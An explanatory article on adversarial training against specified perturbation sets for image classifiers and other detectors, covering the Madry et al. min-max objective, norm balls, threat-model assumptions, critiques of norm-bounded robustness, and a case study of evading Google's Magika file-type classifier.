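# Adversarial training against a specified perturbation set: the practice since Madry et al. (2018)

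## Background: adversarial examples and worst-case training

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs. The trainer first specifies which alterations count, for example changing every pixel of an image by up to a small fixed amount. The model is then trained on inputs with the most damaging of these alterations instead of on the original data. The standard form of the method comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which later work usually cites as Madry et al. (2018). Most research on the method, like most of the examples here, concerns image classifiers.

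### Loss and gradient

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel for a colour one, and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. Its output also depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers inside the model. The loss is a number that grows as the output gets worse. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. A probability of 91% gives a loss of 0.09, and a probability of 1% gives a loss of 4.6.

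The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases. Training moves the weights a little in the direction opposite the gradient and repeats this over many batches of images. The same computation, backpropagation, also yields the gradient with respect to the pixels, so an attacker can hold the weights fixed and move the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. In their tutorial slides *Adversarial Robustness*, Mądry and Kolter present the two procedures side by side, with gradient methods finding bad images for given weights as readily as they find good weights for given images.

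### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker designs to make a model err. In this literature, it is usually a slightly changed version of an input that the model classifies correctly. In the slides' illustration, a classifier labels a photograph of a pig as "pig" with 91% probability. Adding a faint pattern, scaled by 0.005, changes the output to "airliner" with 99% probability, though the picture still looks like the same pig.

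Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They chose a wrong label and searched for a small change to the image that would produce it, keeping all pixel values within the valid range. The changes they found were almost invisible. AlexNet, a well-known image network of the time, labelled altered pictures of quite different things "ostrich". Networks with other architectures, or trained on other data, also misclassified many of the altered images. This property, called transfer, matters for security because an attacker can build the image on one model and use it against another.

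The problem is older than deep learning. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) date the field to 2004. That year Dalvi and colleagues, followed shortly by Lowd and Meek, showed that changing a few well-chosen words could get spam past a linear filter. Spammers did best by changing the words with the largest weights first. In 2013 Biggio's group used gradients to evade nonlinear classifiers, with the aim of breaking security systems. Szegedy's group did similar work independently while trying to understand what networks learn.

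Attackers differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe the outputs. A gray-box attacker typically knows the kind of model and the input features but not the weights or the training data, so it trains a substitute model and attacks that instead. Biggio and Roli point out that even a black-box attacker knows something, such as the task and that the inputs are pixels. Adversarial training normally assumes a white-box attacker, since a model that withstands the best-informed attacker also withstands the others.

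### Three ways to measure a change

To say that a change is "small", one needs a measure of size. The usual measures are norms, which turn the list of pixel changes into one number:

- The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.
- The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, the ordinary straight-line distance.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change in any single pixel.

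Take a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, 784 in all, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

| Change to the image | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 pixels move by 0.1 each | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| All 784 pixels move by 0.1 each | 78.4 | 2.8 | 0.1 |

All changes of norm at most ε form a ball of radius ε. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 contains the faint change to the whole image but not the single white pixel, while the reverse is true of an ℓ1 ball of radius 1. The choice of norm therefore affects which kinds of attack are possible, separately from the radius. Biggio and Roli describe the typical ℓ1 attack as salt-and-pepper noise on a few pixels, and the typical ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attack as a slight change to every pixel.

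### Average loss and worst-case loss

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss L small on average over images x and labels y from some distribution D:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,L(\theta, x, y)\,]$$

This formula does not include an attacker. In their lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) conclude that the fragility of ordinary networks is unsurprising. Damaging perturbations are so rare among all possible perturbations that they hardly affect the average loss, so a network can have a very low average loss and still fail badly on inputs close to almost every image.

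The objective of Mądry and colleagues puts the attacker into the formula. Let S be the perturbation set, the set of changes δ that the attacker may add to an image. Then the task is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The maximum inside the brackets is the inner problem, in which the attacker looks for the perturbation in S that raises the loss most for fixed weights and a given image. The minimum on the outside is the outer problem, in which the defender looks for weights that make this worst-case loss small on average. The attacker chooses δ separately for each image after the weights are fixed and known, so the defender cannot rely on keeping them secret.

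### A linear classifier worked by hand

The inner problem can be solved exactly for a linear classifier. Such a classifier multiplies each entry of the input x by a weight, sums the products to get the score w·x, and outputs +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. With weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and input x = (0.5, 0.2, 0.4), the score is 1.0 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.0, so the classifier outputs the correct label, +1.

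An ℓ∞ attacker can move each input by at most ε. Because the inputs contribute to the score separately, the attacker can treat them one at a time, lowering each input that has a positive weight by ε and raising each input that has a negative weight by ε. Each change lowers the score by ε times the absolute value of that input's weight. Together they lower it by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 3.5ε, which is the most that any permitted change can lower it.

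The logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, equals log(1 + e^(−score)) when the label is +1.

| ε | Worst input in the set | Score | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 0.2, 0.4) | 1.0 | 0.313 |
| 0.1 | (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.65 | 0.420 |
| 0.3 | (0.2, 0.5, 0.1) | −0.05 | 0.718 |

The classifier errs at ε = 0.3, which is above the threshold of 1.0/3.5, or about 0.286. *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2015) gives the formulas for other norms. An ℓ2 attacker moves the input along the weight vector and lowers the score by ε times the ℓ2 norm of the weights, here 2.29ε. An ℓ1 attacker applies the whole perturbation to the coordinate with the largest weight and lowers the score by 2ε. Neither attack changes the classifier's answer at ε = 0.3.

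Comparing two sets of weights illustrates the outer problem. The weights (2, 0, 0) also give this input a score of 1.0 and a loss of 0.313, so ordinary training on this example does not favour either set. But their absolute values sum to 2 instead of 3.5, so at ε = 0.3 the worst-case score is 0.4 and the worst-case loss is 0.513, compared with 0.718 for the earlier weights. Training on the worst-case loss favours the second classifier, which produces the same score from fewer and more reliable inputs.

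Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived this worst-case objective for logistic regression. It resembles ℓ1 regularisation, which adds a penalty on the sum of absolute weights to the loss, but it applies the penalty to the score, inside the loss. The penalty therefore has little effect on examples the model classifies with a large margin, where the loss is nearly flat.

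The example also shows why images are so vulnerable. With three inputs, the answer changes only if ε is fairly large. With 784 inputs and weights of absolute size 0.05, an ε of 0.1 can shift the score by 3.92. Randomly moving each pixel up or down by 0.1 typically shifts the score by only about 0.14, because most contributions cancel. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) also treats high dimension as a potential cause of adversarial examples in linear classifiers. In an experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error reached 99% error when every pixel could change by 0.25.

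### Why deep networks have no such formula

The hand calculation works because the gradient of a linear score with respect to the input is the weight vector everywhere, so the best direction at the starting point is the best direction throughout the ball. In a deep network, the gradient depends on the input. Many deep networks use ReLUs, units that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. A network of ReLUs is piecewise linear, and its gradient changes from one piece to the next.

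An attack that follows the gradient can miss an adversarial example even in a model with one input and one ReLU. Let the score be 1 + 0.5x − 5·ReLU(x − 0.1), with x = 0, label +1 and ε = 0.4. At x = 0 the score rises with x, so an attacker who follows the gradient there lowers x to −0.4 and gets a score of 0.8, which is still correct. Raising x to 0.4 gives 1 + 0.2 − 1.5 = −0.3, an error. The gradient at x = 0 doesn't reflect this because the score starts to fall only after x passes 0.1.

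A real network has a vast number of such pieces in thousands of dimensions, and its loss has many local maxima within the ball. One can write the exact search for a small ReLU network as a combinatorial problem, but off-the-shelf solvers cannot handle more than a few hundred hidden units. In practice, attacks therefore give only a lower bound on the inner maximum. If an attack finds a loss of 2, the worst case is at least 2, but another perturbation might reach 5.

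### From Wald to Madry et al.

Mądry and colleagues trace their worst-case formulation to the statistician Abraham Wald, who in 1945 published a paper on decision rules that minimise the maximum risk. The field of robust optimisation later developed from the same principle. The survey *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2010) describes a planner who specifies a set of values the unknown quantities may take, without assigning probabilities to them, and looks for a solution that holds for the whole set. Interest grew quickly in the late 1990s, partly because the worst-case version of a problem can be easier to compute than the probabilistic one. In the survey's portfolio example, 600 worst-case problems took a little under ten minutes in total, while eight instances of the exact probabilistic problem took about 5.2 hours. That advantage depends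 on the structure of the problem and of the set, and deep networks lack the structure needed for it.

Robust optimisation was used for classification before deep learning was. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that a standard regularised classifier is the exact solution of a worst-case problem. They also criticised earlier work as too pessimistic for allowing every training example to suffer its own worst disturbance at once. The objective of Mądry and colleagues has this form, but the criticism seems weaker there because an attacker, unlike random noise, can choose the worst change for each input.

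The decisive early step for deep networks was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues. They argued that networks behave almost linearly near a given input, so the method that works on linear models should work on them too. FGSM computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves each pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. Szegedy's group had needed a slow search for every image, but FGSM needs only one gradient computation, which made training on adversarial examples practical. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a network trained without adversarial examples misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples at ε = 0.25. Training on an equal mixture of original and FGSM images reduced this to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise, so the gain came from how the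 perturbations were chosen.

Goodfellow and colleagues already described their procedure as minimising the worst-case error. In 2015 two groups started explicitly from this idea, Huang and colleagues in one paper and Shaham, Yamada and Negahban in *Understanding Adversarial Training*. Both groups wrote training as a minimum over weights of a maximum over perturbations, much as Mądry and colleagues did in 2017. Both replaced the inner maximisation with a linear approximation, and Shaham and colleagues called the exact maximum "intractable in general".

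Madry et al. differed from earlier work partly in searching harder for the worst-case perturbation, using projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps, instead of an attack that takes one large step. They also objected to testing against FGSM alone. Shaham et al. had reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 on such a test. But when pixel values lie between 0 and 1, an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image the same uniform grey. No classifier can tell identical images apart, so the 70% accuracy reflected a weak attack.

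Security researchers had run into the same problem before. According to Biggio and Roli, Šrndić and Laskov attacked a detector of malicious PDF files in 2013 using a method suited to linear classifiers. When the classifier was nonlinear, the attack succeeded with only 0.025% of the files, and Šrndić and Laskov suspected that nonlinearity made the classifier robust. Gradient attacks designed for nonlinear classifiers soon evaded the detector.

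The larger contribution of Mądry and colleagues was to define the guarantee before choosing the attack. Earlier defences typically began with a known attack and hardened the model against it. Mądry and colleagues first specify a perturbation set S and the guarantee that a robust model should have low loss for every perturbation in S. They then use an attack to approximate the inner maximum as closely as possible. A stronger attack can replace it later without changing the goal. If the true inner maximum is small for an image, no attack within S can succeed on that image, including attacks not yet invented. The guarantee is conditional because training only estimates that maximum from below, and it does not cover changes outside S.

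## Stating what the adversary is assumed to be able to do

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may do. The perturbation set S is one part of it. A complete threat model covers all four criteria that NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses to classify attacks on machine learning: the stage at which the attack happens and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

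*VoteAlign* (2026), which compares methods of detecting adversarial images, makes typical assumptions about the attacker. The attacker has the architecture and weights of an image classifier and can compute its gradients. Starting from an image that the classifier labels correctly, the attacker may change each pixel value by at most 3/255 of its range. The attack is untargeted, meaning that it succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label while the original label remains correct. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, so a model that resists every untargeted attack within the perturbation set also resists every targeted one.

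### What each assumption gives the defender

One of the seven assumptions in the usual threat model for adversarial training is that the attacker starts from an input drawn at random from the data distribution D. In the training objective, this is the average over D outside the maximum. The assumption lets the defender measure robustness on an ordinary test set by attacking every image and calculating the share that the model still classifies correctly, called the robust accuracy. This figure applies only to a random starting image. If robust accuracy is 60%, an attacker who can choose the starting image needs only one of the 40% that the model misclassifies under attack.

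The attacker may change the starting input only by a perturbation in S. Some limit is necessary because the attacker could otherwise replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, a case that Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, dismiss as uninteresting. They describe the norm ball as a proxy for visual similarity. The norm ball also gives the trainer a bounded region to search.

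Adversarial training assumes that the correct label stays the same throughout S, so one human label covers the whole ball and the trainer can compute the loss on a perturbed image without relabelling it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call this label propagation. Where the assumption fails, as it does inside some commonly used balls, training pushes the model towards a wrong answer.

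The defender knows S before training, and the attacker keeps to the same S afterwards. This makes adversarial training possible, because the trainer can generate the kinds of input that the attacker will later submit. It also lets research groups compare their models on equal terms.

The defender fixes the model first, and the attacker then studies it and responds, which favours the attacker. Gilmer and colleagues explain that an attack procedure that ignores the defender's model produces a fixed distribution of inputs, so a defender who moves second can collect samples from it and train on them or learn to detect them. Several published detectors looked effective for this reason until Carlini and Wagner designed attacks with the detectors in mind. A defence that holds up when the defender moves first doesn't depend on secrecy or on the attacker failing to adapt. The assumption is somewhat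 pessimistic, since a real spam filter can retrain after each new campaign.

The adversary is assumed to act only at test time, after training has finished. This rules out poisoning attacks, in which the attacker tampers with the training data or the weights, for instance to plant a backdoor (a pattern that triggers a chosen error whenever it appears in an input). The trainer can therefore trust the images and labels. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes that adversarial training can make a classifier more robust around its inputs without detecting a backdoor in the training set.

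Finally, the attacker is assumed to search using gradients. Madry et al. compare this limit to the one in cryptography, where the standard attacker is limited to polynomial-time computation. They conjecture that an attacker limited to gradients will do little better than projected gradient descent (PGD), which would justify using PGD in training to approximate the worst case.

### Knowing the set and knowing the attack

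Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, write that adversarial training assumes the defender "knows the family of attacks that the adversary will employ". This can mean that the defender knows the perturbation set, for example that no pixel will change by more than 8/255. It can also mean that the defender knows how the attacker will pick a perturbation from that set, whether with one gradient step, with a hundred, by random search or by hand.

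Madry and colleagues claim to need knowledge only of the perturbation set S, since their objective contains S and no attack algorithm. But training directly achieves low loss only against the one attack algorithm the trainer uses. Extending this result to the rest of S requires assuming that attackers search with gradients, an empirical assumption that a better search method could overturn.

In the preprint's abstract, Mądry and colleagues promised "a concrete security guarantee that would protect against any adversary", but in the 2018 ICLR abstract they narrowed this to "a well-defined class of adversaries". They also stopped calling security against gradient-based attackers a "broad" guarantee. The later abstract matches the mathematics, because the body of the preprint had already limited the guarantee to perturbations that the attack model allows. Someone who read only the earlier, overstated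 claim might expect protection against a rotated image or a sticker, but an ℓ∞ ball of the usual size contains neither.

### Whether real attackers fit the assumptions

A guarantee against a well-defined class of attackers is useful for security only if real attackers belong to that class. Gilmer and colleagues at Google Brain and Princeton, including Goodfellow, argued in 2018 that most do not. They found that well over fifty papers on defences assumed the attacker receives a random input and may add a perturbation of bounded norm. They then distinguished five cases according to what attackers of real systems can submit.

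| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, changed so that a human cannot tell | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks like a real input to a human | A disguise that gets a banned person past face recognition and guards |
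| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content or payload | Spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The norm-ball rules fit the indistinguishable case best, but even that fit is poor. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is hard to notice but is a large change in any of the usual norms. More importantly, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to make indistinguishable changes, and could not find one. Subtlety often helps attackers, but if they can't manage it, they can make a more visible change or start from another input. For example, someone uploading a pirated boxing match can crop the picture, because viewers will tolerate it.

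An attacker who wants a self-driving car to crash has no reason to alter a stop sign so subtly that only the car misreads it, though this was the most common motivating example in the literature. Covering the sign with a bag or knocking it over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Signs also fall over in the wind, so the car must cope with missing signs even without an attacker. Malware authors need a program that runs and does its damage, and they already encrypt and rewrite their code in ways that change almost all of it. Spammers compose images from scratch to get past filters, so there is no original image to measure a distance from. Gilmer and colleagues prefer work that starts from something attackers actually do. One example is a spam filter that Sculley and colleagues built to withstand deliberate misspellings.

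They add a simple check, the test set attack, in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes that the model will misclassify the input. Every defence they surveyed was open to this attack, because every one made some errors on unmodified test inputs. Many of the defences increased those errors, which makes the attack more likely to work.

Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on this point and thought the right trade-off depends on how often attackers appear in deployment. Suppose a defence lowers accuracy on unmodified inputs by c points and raises accuracy under attack by g points, and attackers supply a share p of all inputs. The defence reduces total errors when pg > (1 − p)c, or equivalently when p > c/(c + g). With c = 10 and g = 40, attackers must supply more than 20% of inputs. For one published defence, tested against a ten-step attack, the break-even share was 7.1%. A stronger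 attack would probably have raised that figure by reducing g. The calculation treats all errors as equally serious, whereas a bank or an email provider would weight them differently.

Evidence gathered since 2018 mostly supports Gilmer and colleagues on how attackers behave. In a study described by NIST, researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. This isn't conclusive, because the sample excludes attacks that fooled the detector completely. In the second half of 2020, the identity-verification company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats an earlier finding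 by Apruzzese and colleagues that there is no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade a network-intrusion detector. Outsiders normally can't access such a detector's weights or query it freely.

### Replies in defence of the norm ball

Mądry and colleagues called robustness against well-defined classes of adversaries a "stepping stone" and left richer notions of visual similarity to future research. They did not present the ℓ∞ ball as a full account of real attacks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy likewise intended norm-bounded examples as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate and whose solution might generalise to harder problems. Gilmer and colleagues respond that the best solutions only optimise the toy measure and do not seem to generalise.

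Another reply is that norm balls help researchers measure progress. Rando and colleagues, writing mainly about language models, call robustness in a norm ball "necessary" but "not sufficient" for real robustness, and say it allows quantitative comparison between methods. Research on language models usually lets the attacker write any text, which they argue has made progress harder to define and measure. They recommend that researchers state whether they are studying a real vulnerability or trying to advance scientific understanding, since well-defined sub-problems suit the second aim. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) makes a similar case. Zhao calls the norm ball "a threat model, not a complete theory of perceptual similarity", and values it for making the attacker's power explicit and reproducible.

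Robustness inside the ball is necessary for withstanding real attacks if the attacker can produce every input in the ball. For example, a pirate who can crop a video can also shift its pixel values slightly, so a copyright filter that fails inside the ball will fail in practice against a capable enough pirate. But if most points in the ball correspond to no possible input, a model can fail at those points and still withstand every real attack.

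RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, lists several uses to explain why norm-bounded robustness is still interesting. These include security, transfer learning (reusing a trained network for a new task), interpretability, generalisation, robustness to unseen perturbations and more stable training of image generators. Most of them don't involve an attacker, which fits the suggestion by Gilmer and colleagues that researchers present this work as a contribution to machine learning in general. But the list doesn't answer their objection for anyone who adopts the method for security.

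NIST counts adversarial training among three classes of defence that have proved resilient, but notes that it takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on clean data. Although adversarial training normally assumes a white-box attacker, NIST describes black-box attacks as the most practical.

### Deriving the set from the application

Someone protecting a real system can keep the min-max objective and replace the ball with a set describing what its attackers can do. Sometimes only the radius needs to come from the application. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six US election security experts looked at physical adversarial examples and voted on which noise levels were imperceptible. The majority settled on 16/255 for the ℓ∞ norm and 2 for the ℓ2 norm.

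Tabular data needs a different kind of perturbation set. *FraudBench* (2026) lists typical constraints on financial records: some fields cannot change, amounts must be positive, a category must be one of the permitted values, and related fields must agree arithmetically. For example, an applicant whose age the lender has verified might request an interest-free loan of 12,000, repaid over 24 months at 500 a month. An attack in an ℓ∞ ball might raise the monthly payment while lowering the total and the age. The lender's software could reject such a record before it reaches any model. If the term is also fixed, the applicant can only change the total and the payment together, so the attack has one dimension to search instead of four.

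Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, write the constraints as a collection Ω and admit only inputs that satisfy all of them. Combined with a size limit, this gives the set

$$S_\Omega(x) = \{\delta : \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon \ \text{ and } \ x+\delta \ \text{satisfies every constraint in } \Omega\}.$$

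The FENCE attack searches a constrained set by taking gradient steps and repairing the record so that it meets the constraints again. Even a constrained set can leave out much of a real adversary's situation. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) lets its attacks change only certain features of a loan application, but still describes them as stylised because they ignore borrowers' incentives and institutions' checks.

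Malware raises a further problem. A detector usually works on a list of features computed from a program, and an attacker has to change the program itself. A perturbed feature list may match no working program, or none that anyone knows how to build. The size of the change hardly matters either, since, as *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) points out, the victim does not look at the binary code. The natural set consists of all programs with the same behaviour. If z is the program, φ the function that computes its features and 𝒯 the collection of available behaviour-preserving transformations, the inner problem becomes

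$$\max_{T\in\mathcal{T}} L(\theta, \phi(T(z)), y).$$

*REPLICANT* (2026) uses a set of this kind for Android malware. Its transformations insert code fragments from harmless apps into malicious ones, and each fragment's effect on the features is known. The attacker chooses which fragments to insert.

Realistic sets take far longer to search. In the malware experiments of Dyrmishi and colleagues, PGD needed 0.002 seconds per example and a realistic attack 45.3. At those rates, perturbing each of 10,000 files once takes 20 seconds with PGD and more than five days with the realistic attack, and adversarial training needs new copies throughout. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that training on unrealistic examples protected a botnet detector well against realistic attacks, helped text classifiers only a little and did not help malware detection. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*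 (2026) also found that robustness did not transfer reliably in either direction between norm-bounded changes and changes to working binaries.

### A worked example: file types in Gmail

Gmail sends each attachment to a malware scanner that specialises in its file type. It determines the type partly with Magika, Google's open-source neural network, which reads 512 bytes from each of the beginning, middle and end of a file. The following threat model is based on the study by Nasr and colleagues.

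- Goal: deliver a working malicious file by making Magika report any wrong type, so that an unsuitable scanner checks the file.
- Knowledge: the architecture and weights of Magika.
- Permitted actions: change any bytes that leave the file usable and its malicious behaviour intact, and rename the file.
- Excluded: tampering with Magika's training, and reusing malware that Gmail's signature scanner already recognises.

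The list includes renaming because Gmail appeared to send any file ending in ".pdf" to the PDF scanner, regardless of how Magika classified it. The researchers had to remove the extension for their attack to work, and a set of allowed byte changes would not cover that step.

| Assumption | Does it hold? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The starting input is a random draw from the data | No | The attacker writes or chooses the malicious file |
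| Changes stay within a set | Yes, though the set is not a small ball | The file must still work, but the attacker has no reason to change few bytes |
| The correct label survives | Yes | A PDF that still opens as a PDF has the same type as before |
| The defender knows the set, and it stays fixed | Partly | The file formats are known, but nothing fixes a maximum number of changed bytes |
| The defender moves first and the attacker sees the model | Yes, at the time of the study | Gmail used the publicly released weights |
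| The attack comes at test time | Yes | The attacker only sends attachments |
| The attacker searches with gradients | Plausible | The weights are public, and a gradient-guided change of 13 bytes fooled Magika in 90% of cases |

For their defences, Nasr and colleagues no longer assumed that the attacker could see the model. Gmail would keep its weights secret, so the attacker would have to train substitute models and hope that the attacks transferred. Adversarial training still did poorly. The researchers trained models against changes of up to 5, 10 or 15 bytes, and attacks that exceeded a model's training limit almost always succeeded. Most common file formats let an attacker change more than 1,000 of the first 2,048 bytes. Raising the limit was impractical because accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97% at 10 bytes and to below 90% at 15. Google instead deployed another of the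 researchers' defences, which required a well-resourced attacker to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

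## Choosing the norm and the radius

When no application dictates the perturbation set, most researchers working on images use an ℓ∞ ball with one of a few customary radii. This choice determines which inputs the model learns to treat alike. The radius needs to be large enough to include the attacks that matter, but not so large that the model learns to ignore real differences between images.

### Why ℓ∞ became the default

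Goodfellow and colleagues gave the original reason for using the ℓ∞ norm. Cameras and image files record each pixel with limited precision, so a classifier should not change its answer when every pixel changes by less than that precision. The ℓ∞ norm fits this argument because it limits the change to each pixel separately. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls the norm a "reasonable but arbitrary choice", since it gives the same size to a change in one corner pixel as to the same change across the whole picture. The argument also supports only tiny radii. An ordinary image file stores 256 levels per colour value, spaced 1/255 apart, so a radius of 8/255 lets every value move by up to eight levels, which is more than the file's precision.

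The ℓ∞ norm was also convenient because it makes it simple to keep a multi-step attack inside the ball. If a step takes the image outside, the attack only has to clip each value separately. With a radius of 8/255, a colour value of 100 may range from 92 to 108, so 111 is clipped to 108. An ℓ2 ball requires rescaling the whole perturbation. The ℓ∞ norm also suits the sign steps of FGSM, which Madry and colleagues kept for their multi-step attack because they make the step size easier to set. Four steps of 2/255 can move a pixel from its original value to the edge of an 8/255 ball, however large or small the gradient is.

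Finally, small ℓ∞ changes are usually hard to see, since no pixel changes much.

### The customary radii

CIFAR-10 is a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures in ten classes. ImageNet contains larger photographs in many more classes. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Norm | Radius | Largest change, in levels out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞ | 0.3 | 76 for every pixel |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 (0.031) | 8 for every colour value |
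| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 4/255 (0.016) | 4 for every colour value |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 0.5 (about 128/255) | 2.3 for every colour value, or about 128 for a single one |

Mądry and colleagues used the first two radii without deriving them. They said only that the perturbation set should capture perceptual similarity and that earlier work had studied the ℓ∞ ball as a "natural notion". Later researchers kept the same radii to compare results, and *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) still lists 8/255 and 128/255 among its "common experimental settings". The radii are therefore largely conventions rather than values based on measurements of what people can see or attackers can do.

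MNIST tolerates a large radius because most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues point out in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that a classifier can round every pixel to 0 or 1 with little loss of accuracy, and rounding removes most changes smaller than 0.5. Larger images need a smaller radius. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) argues that the radius should depend on the norm and therefore on the number of inputs. Changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 1.74. The same change to all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour image has an ℓ2 norm of 12.2.

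Robust accuracies for different norms are not comparable. On CIFAR-10, neither the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 nor the customary ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 contains the other. The ℓ∞ ball includes changes with an ℓ2 norm of 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 radius, while the ℓ2 ball includes a change of 0.5 to a single colour value, about sixteen times the ℓ∞ radius.

Choosing a larger radius to be safe lowers accuracy on unmodified images. In *SORA* (2026), which proposes a fast form of adversarial training, accuracy on unmodified CIFAR-10 images fell from 87.9% with a training radius of 4/255 to 79.9% at 8/255 and 67.7% at 16/255. A smaller radius leaves the model vulnerable to perturbations just outside it. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network with a radius of 0.3, and its accuracy dropped sharply soon after the attack radius passed that value.

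### An upper limit on the radius

A radius of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image the same grey. At 0.3, the attacker can raise black pixels to 0.3 and lower white ones to 0.7, which leaves the digit faded but readable.

Perfect robust accuracy can become impossible at radii well below 0.5. Suppose two images belong to different classes and no pixel differs between them by more than 2ε. The attacker can move each image halfway towards the other, producing the same picture from both, and no classifier can label that picture correctly for both. Perfect robust accuracy is therefore possible only at radii below half the smallest ℓ∞ distance between differently labelled images. Estimates of this limit from a dataset are optimistic, because the dataset contains only a small fraction of the images that people would recognise and may miss closer pairs.

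### Harmless changes outside the ball

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argue in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that closeness in a norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. A norm ball can therefore exclude images that look like the original while including others that look different.

A norm ball can be too small to include a change that a viewer would hardly notice. Suppose an image shows a white vertical line on a black background, one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Moving the line sideways by one pixel turns 20 pixels black and 20 others white, so the change has an ℓ1 norm of 40, an ℓ2 norm of 6.3 and an ℓ∞ norm of 1. An ℓ∞ ball would need a radius of 1 to include this change, and a ball that large contains every possible image. Gilmer and colleagues make the same objection to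 raising ε in general, since at any given distance from a photograph, some images look almost identical to it and others look obviously different.

Changing the norm brings the distance only a little closer to human perception. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) compared several distances, including norms of a neural network's internal activations, with people's judgements of when two images become just noticeably different. None matched those judgements. The ℓ3 norm on pixels came closest but left considerable variation unexplained. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), however, a different network-based distance called LPIPS correlated well with how often people noticed a change. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes it as an open question whether training inside a small ball helps against large changes that keep the label.

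### Whether people notice the customary changes

In Redgrave and Czajka's *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people recruited online each saw 50 bird photographs, some of them attacked, and judged whether each had been altered. Participants identified over 80% of the changes at 8/255, a size researchers often describe as imperceptible. They also identified most of the changes at 4/255, but almost always missed the smallest ones.

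Other studies give different detection rates. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers comparing faces side by side spotted changes of 16/255 in 88.3% of cases but could not distinguish images altered by 4/255. The election-security experts mentioned earlier had voted to treat 16/255 as imperceptible. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), people flagged only 27.4% of attacked images at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255.

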